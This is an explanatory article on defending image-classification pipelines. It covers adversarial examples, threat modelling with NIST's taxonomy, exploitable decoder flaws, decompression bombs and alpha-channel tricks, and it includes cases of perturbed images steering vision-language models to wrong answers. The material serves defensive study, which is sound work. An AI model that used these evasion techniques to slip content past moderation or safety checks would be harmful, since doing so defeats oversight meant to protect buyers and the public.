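# Securing image analysis systems against manipulated images

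## What an image analysis system does with a picture

An image analysis system is software that takes in a picture, computes an answer to a question about it (such as which object it shows, whose face it is or whether there is a tumour) and either acts on the answer or passes it to a person. Such systems help steer cars, read medical scans, inspect goods on production lines and moderate online posts. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists all of these uses among the targets. The pictures often come from strangers who gain from a wrong answer, so the operator has to deal with untrusted images, whose content or file an attacker may have chosen or altered.

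In a hypothetical online marketplace, sellers upload 1,000,000 photographs a day, which the marketplace screens for prohibited goods. Sellers have manipulated 100 of these photographs so that the screening misses what is for sale. Each photograph measures 2,240 by 2,240 pixels, and software reduces it to 224 by 224 before a learned model checks it for prohibited goods. Listings that the model flags go to a human reviewer, while the rest go live and no employee ever looks at them. The pipeline is everything that happens to an image from its arrival until its listing goes to a reviewer or goes live.

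### From the camera to the model input

One of the 100 photographs shows a flick knife on a kitchen table. The phone's sensor measured the light, and the phone compressed the measurements into a JPEG file. A JPEG stores brightness and colour separately, as coefficients of wave patterns over small blocks, so software has to calculate the red, green and blue values of each pixel. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) lists the steps: read the bytes, decode the variable-length code, restore the coefficients to their original order and scale, turn them into pixel values with an inverse cosine transform, and convert the colours.

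Two correct JPEG decoders can produce different pixels from the same file. The standard does not require bit-identical output, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out, and some libraries use a faster, less exact transform than others. For *SysNoise* (2023), researchers trained image models with one vendor's decoding and resizing software, then tested them with other common software. Even without an attacker, these mismatches, together with differences in how the hardware ran the model, lowered classification accuracy by up to 9.97%.

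The next step is to turn the picture upright. Phones often save a picture sideways, with a tag that tells software how far to rotate it. A program that ignores the tag analyzes the picture sideways.

The software then shrinks the photograph, because most classifiers take images of a fixed size. Here it shrinks tenfold in each direction, from 5,017,600 pixels to 50,176, so each remaining pixel replaces a hundred original ones. Its value depends on the resizing method. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel and drops the other 99. Bilinear resizing, in its plain form, averages the nearest four. With three colour values per pixel, the resized image is an array of 150,528 numbers.

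The last step changes the scale of those numbers. A typical recipe, from the documentation of PyTorch's *resnet50*, a ready-trained classifier that anyone can download, scales each value to the range from 0 to 1, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. A red value of 200 out of 255 becomes 0.784, then (0.784 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 1.31. Before this, the recipe resizes the picture to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 by 224, which discards about 23% of a square photograph. The marketplace does not crop. If it did, a seller could avoid detection by placing the knife near the edge of the picture.

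All the steps before the model are called preprocessing, and the array they produce is the model input. The model receives only the 150,528 numbers in this array, not the whole photograph that a person sees in the listing.

### What the classifier computes, and why it is so sure

A classifier is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training adjusts them until the formula gives the right labels for a large set of labelled pictures; the resnet50 network has 25.6 million. For each class the formula yields one number, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into shares that add up to one:

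$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{z_r}}$$

Suppose the marketplace's model has two classes, prohibited and permitted. Logits of 2 for "prohibited" and 0 for "permitted" give a score of 0.88 for "prohibited". The marketplace compares that score with a threshold it has chosen and sends the listing to a reviewer if the score is at or above it. A lower threshold catches more knives but also sends reviewers more permitted items, such as umbrellas. Some systems now replace the classifier with a vision-language model, which is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. The other stages stay much the same, although the possible answers are no longer limited to a short list.

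For pictures unlike the training data, a score of 0.99 is a very poor estimate of the chance that the model is right. One reason is that the formula makes the shares add up to one, so a model with two classes must divide the full score between them for every picture, even one of television static.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a network made of weighted sums and ReLU steps (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero) becomes nearly certain of its answer when almost any input is multiplied by a large enough number. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. Because there are only finitely many regions, an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually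 enters one that it never leaves. In that region, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows steadily with distance, and softmax turns the gap into near-certainty, even though the input looks no more like the predicted class. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 6 gives 0.998 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

The theorem relies on scaling an image up without limit, which real images don't allow because their pixel values cannot exceed 1. The proof also does not cover vision transformers, a newer design whose layers are not piecewise linear, so the measurements are more useful here than the proof. Hein and his co-authors trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The network's top score averaged 0.949 on new pictures of the same kinds, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.825 on smoothed noise. When they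 searched near each noise image for the version that scored highest, the average was 1.000. They also scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then forced the values back into the valid range for images. In 99.9% of trials, the confidence was still above 95%.

Extra training on noise reduced the worst-case noise figure from 1.000 to 0.112 without lowering ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, which contains photographs of other everyday things, the average top score was 0.764 both before and after. The CIFAR-100 result matters more for a marketplace, since sellers upload unfamiliar objects far more often than static. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proposed adding an extra class that provably prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, but this guarantee also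 covers only far-away inputs. An attacker can also search for images that fool a classifier. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used such a search to find images that mean nothing to people but that classifiers labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

Vision transformers also have this problem. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examines the top softmax score of one such network, which computes its answer from 768 internal features. At any given input, small movements in 767 of the 768 directions leave the score practically unchanged, so a picture can be quite untypical of its supposed class without the score dropping. A stricter threshold is of limited help because scores cluster near the maximum. *ADS-C* (2026), for example, reports a median top score above 0.99999 for a classifier on CIFAR-10. Deployed systems accept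 confident answers automatically, as Shin and Kim stress, so a confident error goes unnoticed. In the marketplace, a knife with a score of 0.001 for "prohibited" would be accepted this way.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

Attackers were exploiting learned classifiers years before researchers tried it on photographs. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes got a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. In 2005 spammers began to hide their text inside attached images. Filter makers added text recognition, and the spammers covered the images with noise patterns to defeat it.

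Image classifiers had their turn in December 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified picture $x$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a label $l$ of their choice:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $m$ the number of values in the picture. They could solve this only approximately, which was enough. AlexNet, then a leading network, labelled a whole set of their altered pictures "ostrich", and people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. The average distortion was 0.0065, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is less than two of a pixel value's 255 steps. Szegedy and his co-authors coined the name adversarial example for such pictures: inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a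 model gives a wrong answer while people would still give the right one.

In the same paper's tests on handwritten digits, deliberate changes cut accuracy to zero, while random noise about 16 times as large, enough to make the digits barely legible, left it at 51%. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks, so an attacker could use this transfer but not rely on it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the networks being close to linear, which lets many tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, add up.

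To make a precise claim about resistance to such changes, a defender has to state how large a change counts. This belongs in the threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. The largest change to the input that the threat model allows is called the perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$). Two common measures of size are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

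Suppose an input has only three numbers, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and an attacker changes them to 0.53, 0.20 and 0.76. The changes are 0.03, 0 and −0.04. Their L-infinity norm is 0.04, and their L2 norm is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$. The attack is therefore within a budget of 0.04 under the L-infinity norm but exceeds it under the L2 norm.

On a full-size image, the two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. If a seller shifts all 150,528 values by 4/255, or four steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the L-infinity norm is only 0.016 but the L2 norm is about 6.1. If the seller instead turns a single black pixel white, the L-infinity norm is 1, its maximum, and the L2 norm is 1.7. Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Most people would consider 4/255 a small change, but it can be enough to cause a classification error. Guo and colleagues show a robin that a classifier recognised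 with 98.23% confidence and then got wrong after changes of at most 4/255 per value.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. PyTorch reports 76.1% and 80.9% for two sets of weights of the same resnet50 network on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. If the marketplace tests 1,000 photographs, gets 950 right, and still gets 300 right after an attack at 4/255, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 30%. A stronger attack within the same budget could lower the 30%, so that figure is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against every attack within the budget.

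Biggio and Roli warn that the more accurate of two classifiers may well fail sooner under attack. The marketplace's daily statistics would not reveal this, because overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points even if all 100 manipulated photographs got through.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, puts grey-box attacks in between, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights, and treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test against the worst case. Real attackers may come close to that worst case, because if the marketplace adapted its model from a public one, any seller can download the weights it started from. Even a seller who knows nothing about the model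 learns from each upload whether the listing goes live.

### Four ways to hide the same knife

A person selling a knife wants the system to give a low score to a photograph that will still attract buyers. The model's weights are only one place to look for a way to get that score.

The seller can alter the image file. If the marketplace's decoder and the buyer's browser handle part of the file differently, such as the orientation tag, the model receives a different picture from the one customers see. The model's answer may still be correct for the picture it received.

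Attackers can also exploit the resizing step. Plain bilinear reduction by a factor of ten uses at most 4 of every 100 original pixels, so a seller who controls those pixels controls the resized image (an image-scaling attack). Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, built pairs of visibly different images that have opposite correct answers to the same question but are bit-identical after resizing. Any model must treat both images in a pair alike because it receives the same input, so improving the model cannot be relied on as a defense. The construction worked for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations the researchers examined, and they proved that it could not work for the other three, which suggests that the choice of resizing method matters a good deal.

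The seller can also alter pixels, as Szegedy and his co-authors did, but the changes must then survive decoding and shrinking. Vision-language models are also vulnerable. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes how engineers altered a picture of a red traffic light until PaliGemma 2, an open model, answered "go" when asked whether to stop or go. A different alteration made it answer "eject", which the designers of a driving system might never have planned for.

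Finally, the seller can change the scene itself by laying a printed sticker beside the knife. The sticker is an adversarial patch, a small region whose content is freely chosen to mislead a model. NVIDIA's engineers found that small differences in placement, lighting or camera noise stopped their own patches from working. This gives some protection to a car that passes a sign once, but less to the marketplace, whose sellers can take fifty photographs and upload them until one gets through.

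Better training helps against altered pixels and, to some extent, against stickers. It does nothing about a file that decodes in two ways or a resize that removes the knife from the picture, and a seller who fails with one method can try another. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned models and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. That boundary is sensible for a taxonomy, but if the machine learning team works from it alone and the security team treats pictures as harmless data, neither team will take responsibility for securing the decoder.

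## Deciding which attackers and manipulations to defend against

The marketplace should write its threat model before it spends anything on defences. One page is enough if it is specific about who the attackers are, what they can change and what each attempt costs them. The page should also name a person responsible for each part of the pipeline, including the decoder.

### Writing the threat model

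Deciding which attackers to defend against starts with the harmful outcome and who gains from it. For example, a seller profits when a listing for a flick knife goes live and a buyer finds it. If the model misses the knife but a word filter blocks the listing because of its title, the attack has failed. "The model misclassifies an image" is therefore too vague a description of the harm. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) recommends describing attackers by their aims against the whole system, because the model is only one component of it.

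The next step is to list which of the file, the scene, the camera feed and the training data the attacker can alter. A seller controls the file and the scene completely. The marketplace accepts files from any source, so it has no camera feed to protect, whereas a bank that asks for a live selfie would make the feed a high priority. If the marketplace retrains its model on uploaded photographs, sellers can also influence the training data, which is known as poisoning.

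The next entry is what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. "White-box" and "black-box" are too loose to describe this. In published papers, Apruzzese and colleagues found one white-box attacker who has the training data, another who does not, and a "black-box" attacker who already has models trained for the same task. It is safer to state separately whether the attacker has access to the weights, the training data, the public model that the operator started from, the scores, and the decisions.

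The threat model must also state which changes the attacker may make to an image. A norm-bounded attacker may alter every value of the model input, but only by a small amount, such as 4/255. A patch attacker is instead limited in area, for example to a square of 50 by 50 pixels, which is 5% of the marketplace's model input. The broadest definition allows any image that a person would still understand the same way. This definition describes the seller best, but it is the hardest to test because no formula can determine whether a buyer would still see a knife.

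The last factor to consider is the resources an attack requires. Researchers usually measure these by counting queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, teams had to get phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. An attacker who values time might prefer the third-place team's method, so the estimate should include working hours as well as money.

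For the marketplace, the page could look like this, with invented prices and limits:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | A listing for a prohibited item goes live without review |
| Who gains | The seller, by about $40 per knife |
| What the seller can touch | The file and the scene; the training data, if the marketplace retrains on uploads |
| What the seller knows | The rules, whether each listing went live, perhaps the public model behind the classifier; no scores |
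| Attempts | 50 uploads per account |
| Changes that count | Any photograph in which a buyer would still recognise the item |
| Cost of an attempt | Two minutes per upload; $20 for a new account |

### If the seller could see the scores

Changing one entry can change which defences work. Suppose the seller's app showed the model's score next to each decision, perhaps to help honest sellers.

Suppose the knife photograph's logit for "prohibited" is 3.9 higher than its logit for "permitted". This gap gives a score of 0.98, and the marketplace flags any score of 0.5 or above. The seller can set each of eight details, such as lighting and blade angle, in two ways. One lowers the gap by 0.5 and the other raises it by 0.5, but the seller does not know which. If the seller makes all eight choices correctly, the gap falls to −0.1, the score is 0.48 and the listing is published. If one choice is wrong,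 the score is 0.71 and the listing goes to a reviewer.

A seller who sees only decisions must guess among 256 combinations, and each failure rules out just one. Finding the right combination takes about 128 uploads on average, or more than four hours. With the 50 uploads one account allows, the seller succeeds about 20% of the time. A seller who sees scores can upload the original, test the eight details one at a time and then combine the right versions, which takes at most ten uploads and twenty minutes.

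The limit of 50 uploads is therefore a useful defence only in the first case. With visible scores, the marketplace would have to cut the limit below ten, which would annoy honest sellers, or make the model much harder to mislead. Hiding the scores is easier. The danger of showing them has been known since at least 2017, when labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* presented an attack that needs only the scores of a few likely classes, which is what Google's commercial vision service returned.

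However, hiding scores only slows the search. A seller who gets one photograph accepted with the knife almost covered by a cloth can uncover the blade bit by bit and see when the decision changes. The marketplace can also make its decisions less informative. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers, the first of which are meant to stop bulk attempts. Its response depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not learn which action led to detection.

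### Using NIST's taxonomy as a checklist

A team that writes its own list of attacks will forget some. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), groups attacks by what the attacker wants and gives each one an identifier. Availability attacks stop other people from using the system, integrity attacks make it give the answer the attacker wants, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. A separate supply-chain group covers tampering by whoever provides the model. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, meaning attempts to get around a developer's restrictions on a model.

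For classifiers and other predictive systems, the taxonomy also links each attack to the capabilities it requires. There are six: control of training data, of the model, of the images submitted to it, of training labels and of source code, plus the ability to query the model. The checklist works by asking, for each attack, whether anyone outside the company has the necessary capabilities. If somebody does, the attack needs either a defence or a written decision to accept the risk. Part of the marketplace's list might read:

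| Attack and NIST identifier | Capability needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (NISTAML.022), black-box evasion (.025) | Control of the submitted image; queries for the black-box form | Defend first |
| Energy-latency: inputs that make the model slow (.014) | Queries | Set a time limit per image |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Control of training data and submitted images | Defend if retraining on uploads |
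| Model extraction (.031) | Queries | Watch for bulk uploads |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a picture was in the training data (.033) | Queries | Accept the risk |
| Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) | Control of the model | Check where downloaded weights came from |

A hospital would decide differently about membership inference, because a scan's presence in a training set can reveal a diagnosis. A marketplace that uses a vision-language model should also review the generative half of the index, which lists indirect prompt injection (.015) under three of its headings.

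The index has no entry for decoding or resizing, so the marketplace has to add both. It also needs to check the index's identifiers against the chapters, because NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has a June 2025 notice of an error on the page where the index begins. The index doesn't show how often each attack occurs, since an attack that criminals use every day gets the same kind of entry as one that exists only in a laboratory.

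### What real attackers have been caught doing

Most of the evidence on how often attacks occur comes from phishing. Security companies collect phishing attacks in large numbers, and some detectors assess a web page by its appearance, much as the marketplace assesses a photograph.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since the victim of a successful attack may never notice it. They then obtained data from a security company with an image-based phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had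 been known for decades, and no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, which uses a model's weights to show which small changes would mislead it most.

The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A very good adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the experts would never have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but much weaker evidence that no attackers use sophisticated ones. Its presenters acknowledge this near the end of their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

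In a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and reviewed 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible differences accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. Phishers had removed the logo, recoloured it, covered it with a pop-up or added text. Some of these pages may not have been attempts at evasion. Up to 19% of a detector's misses showed an outdated logo, which a phisher could include by accident when copying an old page.

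The other missed pages had logos that looked right to the reviewers. Many scored just below the detector's threshold of 0.83, which Ji and colleagues consider a possible sign of adversarial manipulation. This evidence seems weak, because any missed page scores below the threshold by definition, and "just below" covered scores from 0.6 to 0.83. Ordinary recognition errors would fit the pattern equally well.

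Their controlled test is more informative. They altered the logos of 110 brands, pasted them back into screenshots and paired the screenshots with look-alike web addresses. Phishpedia, one of the detectors, caught 68% of the pages with the original logo and 58% after a standard gradient attack. Blurring the logo lowered this to 32%, and deleting it to 11%. A better-tuned gradient attack might have lowered detection more, but a phisher who saw these results would have little reason to try one.

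Later work has not documented a real attack of this kind. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited Apruzzese for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

### Whether norm-bounded attacks matter

Critics conclude that norm-bounded attacks, which limit how much an image can be changed, are a laboratory convention. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how this small-perturbation threat model applies to deployed vision systems, and argues that much cruder attacks are more probable and just as hard to stop. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases presented as real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It argues that some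 would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, and that in others academics attacked a working product without malice, which leaves it unclear who else would attempt such an attack.

The opposing view is that small perturbations are the minimum a secure model should withstand. The argument is short. Let $B_\epsilon(x)$ be all images within a small budget of photograph $x$, and $S(x)$ all images in which a buyer would still see the same item. If the budget is small enough, every image in the first set also belongs to the second:

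$$B_\epsilon(x) \subseteq S(x)$$

An attacker who can choose from the larger set of manipulations can do at least as much damage as one limited to the smaller set. A model with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 therefore has at most 30% accuracy against the best possible seller, as long as the altered pixels survive decoding and resizing.

This reasoning is sound, but it concerns the best possible seller, while the critics are concerned with the typical one. The disagreement is about how easily an ordinary attacker can find the damaging images. Some of the critics' reasons do not apply to photographs. The 2026 paper on network intrusions points out that outsiders cannot query such a detector and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. A seller, however, gets a result for every upload and can set each pixel freely. An attacker also does not need gradients to find a small perturbation.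 *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who tries random changes and keeps the best.

Cost may decide whether attackers optimise their manipulations. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a tweet reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that the optimisation is cheap, but building a tool whose attacks are varied and leave no obvious mark is expensive. But someone only has to pay for that tool once. If each of the marketplace's 100 manipulated photographs a day is worth $40, sellers could gain up to $4,000 a day, which might well be enough to interest a programmer.

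The marketplace should spend first on defending against the crude tricks, which attackers are known to use. It should also run a norm-bounded test on every new model, because the test is cheap and a bad result proves the model is vulnerable. A good result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the seller can always make a larger change than the test allows.

### Two ways to get the threat model wrong

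A common mistake is to copy the budget from a benchmark. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, traces the popular L-infinity budget of 8/255 to a standard test on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. That number isn't based on how sellers or buyers behave. A seller will upload a grainy photograph with changes of 32/255 if people still buy the knife. The marketplace could show shoppers increasingly distorted photographs and set the budget at the point where they stop recognising the item. It should also test more than one kind of change. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 strengths in which the models did worse than random guessing once the attacker could pick the worst attack for each.

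The other mistake is to write the threat model after choosing the defence. Suppose the marketplace buys a filter that removes faint noise, finds that it works at 4/255, and then declares that its attackers add faint noise and don't know about the filter. The test result is correct, but a seller can still get past the filter with a sticker. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, reports that an earlier review of black-box attacks found the same habits in published work: cherry-picked threat models and tests that were not adaptive, meaning that the attack took no account of the defence. The remedy is mostly to date the threat model before anyone evaluates a product and, when a later version drops an attack, to record who dropped it and why. If the filter does not stop stickers, that is a reason to look for another defence, not to remove stickers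 from the threat model.

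## Receiving and decoding image files safely

The seller controls every byte of an uploaded file, and the decoder reads those bytes before the model receives anything. A malformed file can crash the decoder or let an attacker take over the server it runs on. A valid file can also do harm if the model receives a different picture from the one buyers see.

### How a malformed image takes over a decoder

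Most image decoders are written in C or C++, which do not automatically check whether a program writes only inside the memory it reserved. If a file makes the decoder write past the end of a reserved block, the extra bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to it. If that data includes the address of the code to run next, an attacker who chooses the bytes can make the server run their own commands.

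A well-documented case is CVE-2023-4863 (CVE numbers are public identifiers for security flaws), a flaw in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images. Isosceles' blog post *The WebP 0day* reconstructs the flaw from the patch. WebP's lossless mode uses Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. The file contains the code lengths, and the decoder uses them to build five lookup tables in one block of memory. libwebp took the size of this block from a fixed list. Its developers had calculated these sizes in advance as the most that any valid codes could need. For the last table, with 40 symbols, the maximum was 410 entries.

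The decoder was vulnerable because it wrote entries into a table before checking whether the codes were valid. An attacker could supply four valid tables of the largest possible size, which nearly filled the block, and then an invalid fifth table whose entries were written past the end. The post's test file overflowed a block of 11,816 bytes, and the post reports other inputs that wrote as far as 400 bytes past the end.

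*CVE-2023-5129*, a withdrawn duplicate record in the US National Vulnerability Database, instead attributes the overflow to fixed sizes that were too small because they ignored the second-level tables that hold longer codes. The Isosceles account seems better supported. It comes with a file that triggers the overflow, and a search of every valid code for the 40-symbol table found none that needed more than 410 entries. The patch also fits this account. The decoder now calculates the size of each table without writing anything, so invalid codes fail before they can do damage.

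The flaw affected Chrome, Firefox (Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*) and image-processing libraries such as Magick.NET (GitLab's *CVE-2023-4863*, 2023). Wiz's *CVE-2023-4863* gives 1.3.2 as the first safe version of libwebp. Google patched Chrome five days after Apple's security team reported the problem in September 2023, but by then someone was already using the flaw. Isosceles thinks it was probably the one that attackers used to install Pegasus spyware on the iPhone of a civil society worker in Washington. Apple opened pictures from messages in a sandbox, a process with very few permissions, but the attackers seem to have put their picture inside an attachment that a different, unprotected process opened. A marketplace could make the same mistake by isolating the decoder in front of its model but not the program that makes thumbnails.

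Even a well-tested decoder needs isolation. Google had fuzzed libwebp for years, running it on huge numbers of automatically altered files to see what breaks, but had not found the flaw. A single wrong bit in any of the first four tables makes the decoder reject the file harmlessly, so randomly altered files almost never reach the overflow.

### Decoder flaws in 2025 and 2026

A recent attack targeted an image analysis system, a background service on Samsung phones that scans the owner's pictures to support AI features. Project Zero (2025), Google's vulnerability research team, examined six suspicious files from the attack, which had appeared between July 2024 and February 2025. Several had the kind of name WhatsApp gives to pictures. One file's name ended in .jpeg, but the file was a DNG, a raw camera format. The first decoder could not read it, so the software tried a DNG decoder, which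 contained the flaw the attack exploited.

DNG files can contain processing instructions, such as lens corrections. This file had an instruction to adjust colour plane 5,125 of a picture with three planes. The decoder did not check the number, so the attackers could alter memory at any distance they chose from the picture. Samsung fixed this in April 2025. Notebookcheck reports that Samsung disclosed two more overflows in the same library in September 2026, one in the DNG decoder and one in the JPEG decoder. stack.watch's *Heap Buffer Overflow in libimagecodec.quram.so DNG Decoder (Samsung Android)* (2026) lists no exploitation of the DNG flaw.

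Servers that run models have had similar problems. vLLM is a program for serving language models, including those that take images. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* describes how an invalid image made it return an error message containing a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers cannot aim an overflow, and the leaked address cut the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about eight. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), attackers could combine the leak with an overflow in a JPEG 2000 decoder, which they could reach with a malicious video link. An error message to a seller should therefore say only that the upload failed.

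Pillow, a Python library that many image models use to open files, had an out-of-bounds write in its code for PSD, the Photoshop format. The developers fixed it in February 2026 and again in April, because the first fix did not handle numbers too large for the space that stores them, as Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026) explains. OSV's *GHSA-cfh3-3jmp-rvhc* (2026) gives the workaround of passing Pillow a list of permitted formats that excludes PSD, so programs that already did this were not exposed.

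Refusing uncommon formats isn't enough. In February 2026, the project behind libpng, the standard PNG library, fixed an overflow that had been there for three decades. Valid PNG files could trigger it, but only in programs that reduce the number of colours.

A knife seller is unlikely to discover such a flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2025-43300* (2025), on an Apple image flaw used against selected individuals, mentions brokers who pay up to $15 million for such an attack. Apple patched another such flaw in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Apple squashes zero-day bug exploited in "extremely sophisticated" attack (CVE-2026-86950)* (2026). But the price of such an attack falls sharply once a fix is public, because anyone can study the patch and researchers soon publish files that trigger the crash. An outdated decoder is therefore a greater risk to the marketplace than an unknown flaw.

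### Decompression bombs

A small file can also stop a server by growing enormously when the decoder unpacks it. The memory for the decoded picture is

$$M = w \times h \times c \times b$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height in pixels, $c$ is the number of channels and $b$ the number of bytes per channel. For one of the marketplace's photographs, this is 2,240 × 2,240 × 3 × 1, or about 15 MB.

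A limit on file size may not stop an image that takes up gigabytes of memory once decoded. Suppose a seller uploads an all-black PNG of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, stored with one bit per pixel. Uncompressed, that is about 312 MB, but PNG's compression can shrink long runs of identical bytes roughly a thousandfold, so the file is only about 0.3 MB, smaller than most phone photographs. When the software expands it to three colour channels of one byte each, it takes up 7.5 GB of memory.

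An image file's declared dimensions can make a program try to reserve too much memory, even if the pixel data is missing. Randers-Pehrson (2010) points out in *Defending Libpng Applications Against Decompression Bombs* that the PNG format allows 2.147 billion pixels in each direction. A bug report for the programming language Go concerned a PNG with declared dimensions of 255 by 1,677,721,600. The program tried to reserve eight bytes for each of the 428 billion pixels, or 3.4 terabytes in total. A developer replied that Go can read the dimensions without decoding the picture, and that programs should do this first with untrusted files.

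The check should limit the total number of pixels as well as the width and height. In an old bug discussion, a Mozilla developer gave libpng's default limits as 1,000,000 by 1,000,000 pixels, which would still allow a three-terabyte image at three bytes per pixel.

Some decompression bombs have modest image dimensions. PNG files, for example, can hold compressed data other than pixels, and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned that the libpng update for this problem might not fully protect programs that set no memory limits. Debian's *CVE-2026-40192* describes the same weakness in Pillow, which until April 2026 put no limit on how much compressed data it read from files in FITS, an astronomy format. The operating system therefore has to cap the decoder's memory and running time, whatever the image's dimensions.

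### Valid files that show two different pictures

Of the tricks that use valid files, transparency is the best studied. A PNG can store a fourth value for each pixel, called alpha, which runs from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). A browser blends the pixel with the page behind it. If the stored brightness is $I$, alpha is $a$ and the page has brightness $B$, a buyer sees

$$E = aI + (1-a)B$$

Many loading programs discard alpha and pass $I$ to the model, on the assumption that the colour values alone are the picture. Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, turn this into an attack. The attacker chooses a picture $M$ for the model and a picture $E$ for people, stores $M$ as the colour values, and solves for alpha on a white page, where $B = 1$:

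$$a = \frac{1-E}{1-M}$$

For a pixel that should be 0.1 for the model and 0.7 for the buyer, alpha is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. Since alpha cannot exceed 1, the model's picture must be at least as dark as the buyer's at every pixel. The attack also works only in grey areas, because one alpha value applies to all three colour channels. It could still affect the marketplace, because a steel blade on a white cloth is mostly grey.

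Xia and Chen tested 6,500 attack images on 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services. They found that 98 of the 100 systems discarded alpha, and they report a 100% success rate wherever a system accepted the file format. The models received a clear picture, of a husky for example, and recognised it, so the experiment mostly measured how the loading code treats alpha. In a small test, twenty volunteers saw only the picture meant for people. The count of 98 may well be out of date, because the services included Bard, since renamed Gemini, and the researchers alerted Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

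*Transparency Attacks* (2024) had described the idea a year earlier. In *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), GPT-4 Vision describes a falling share price where a person looking at the same file sees a rising one. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the attack to object detection in video.

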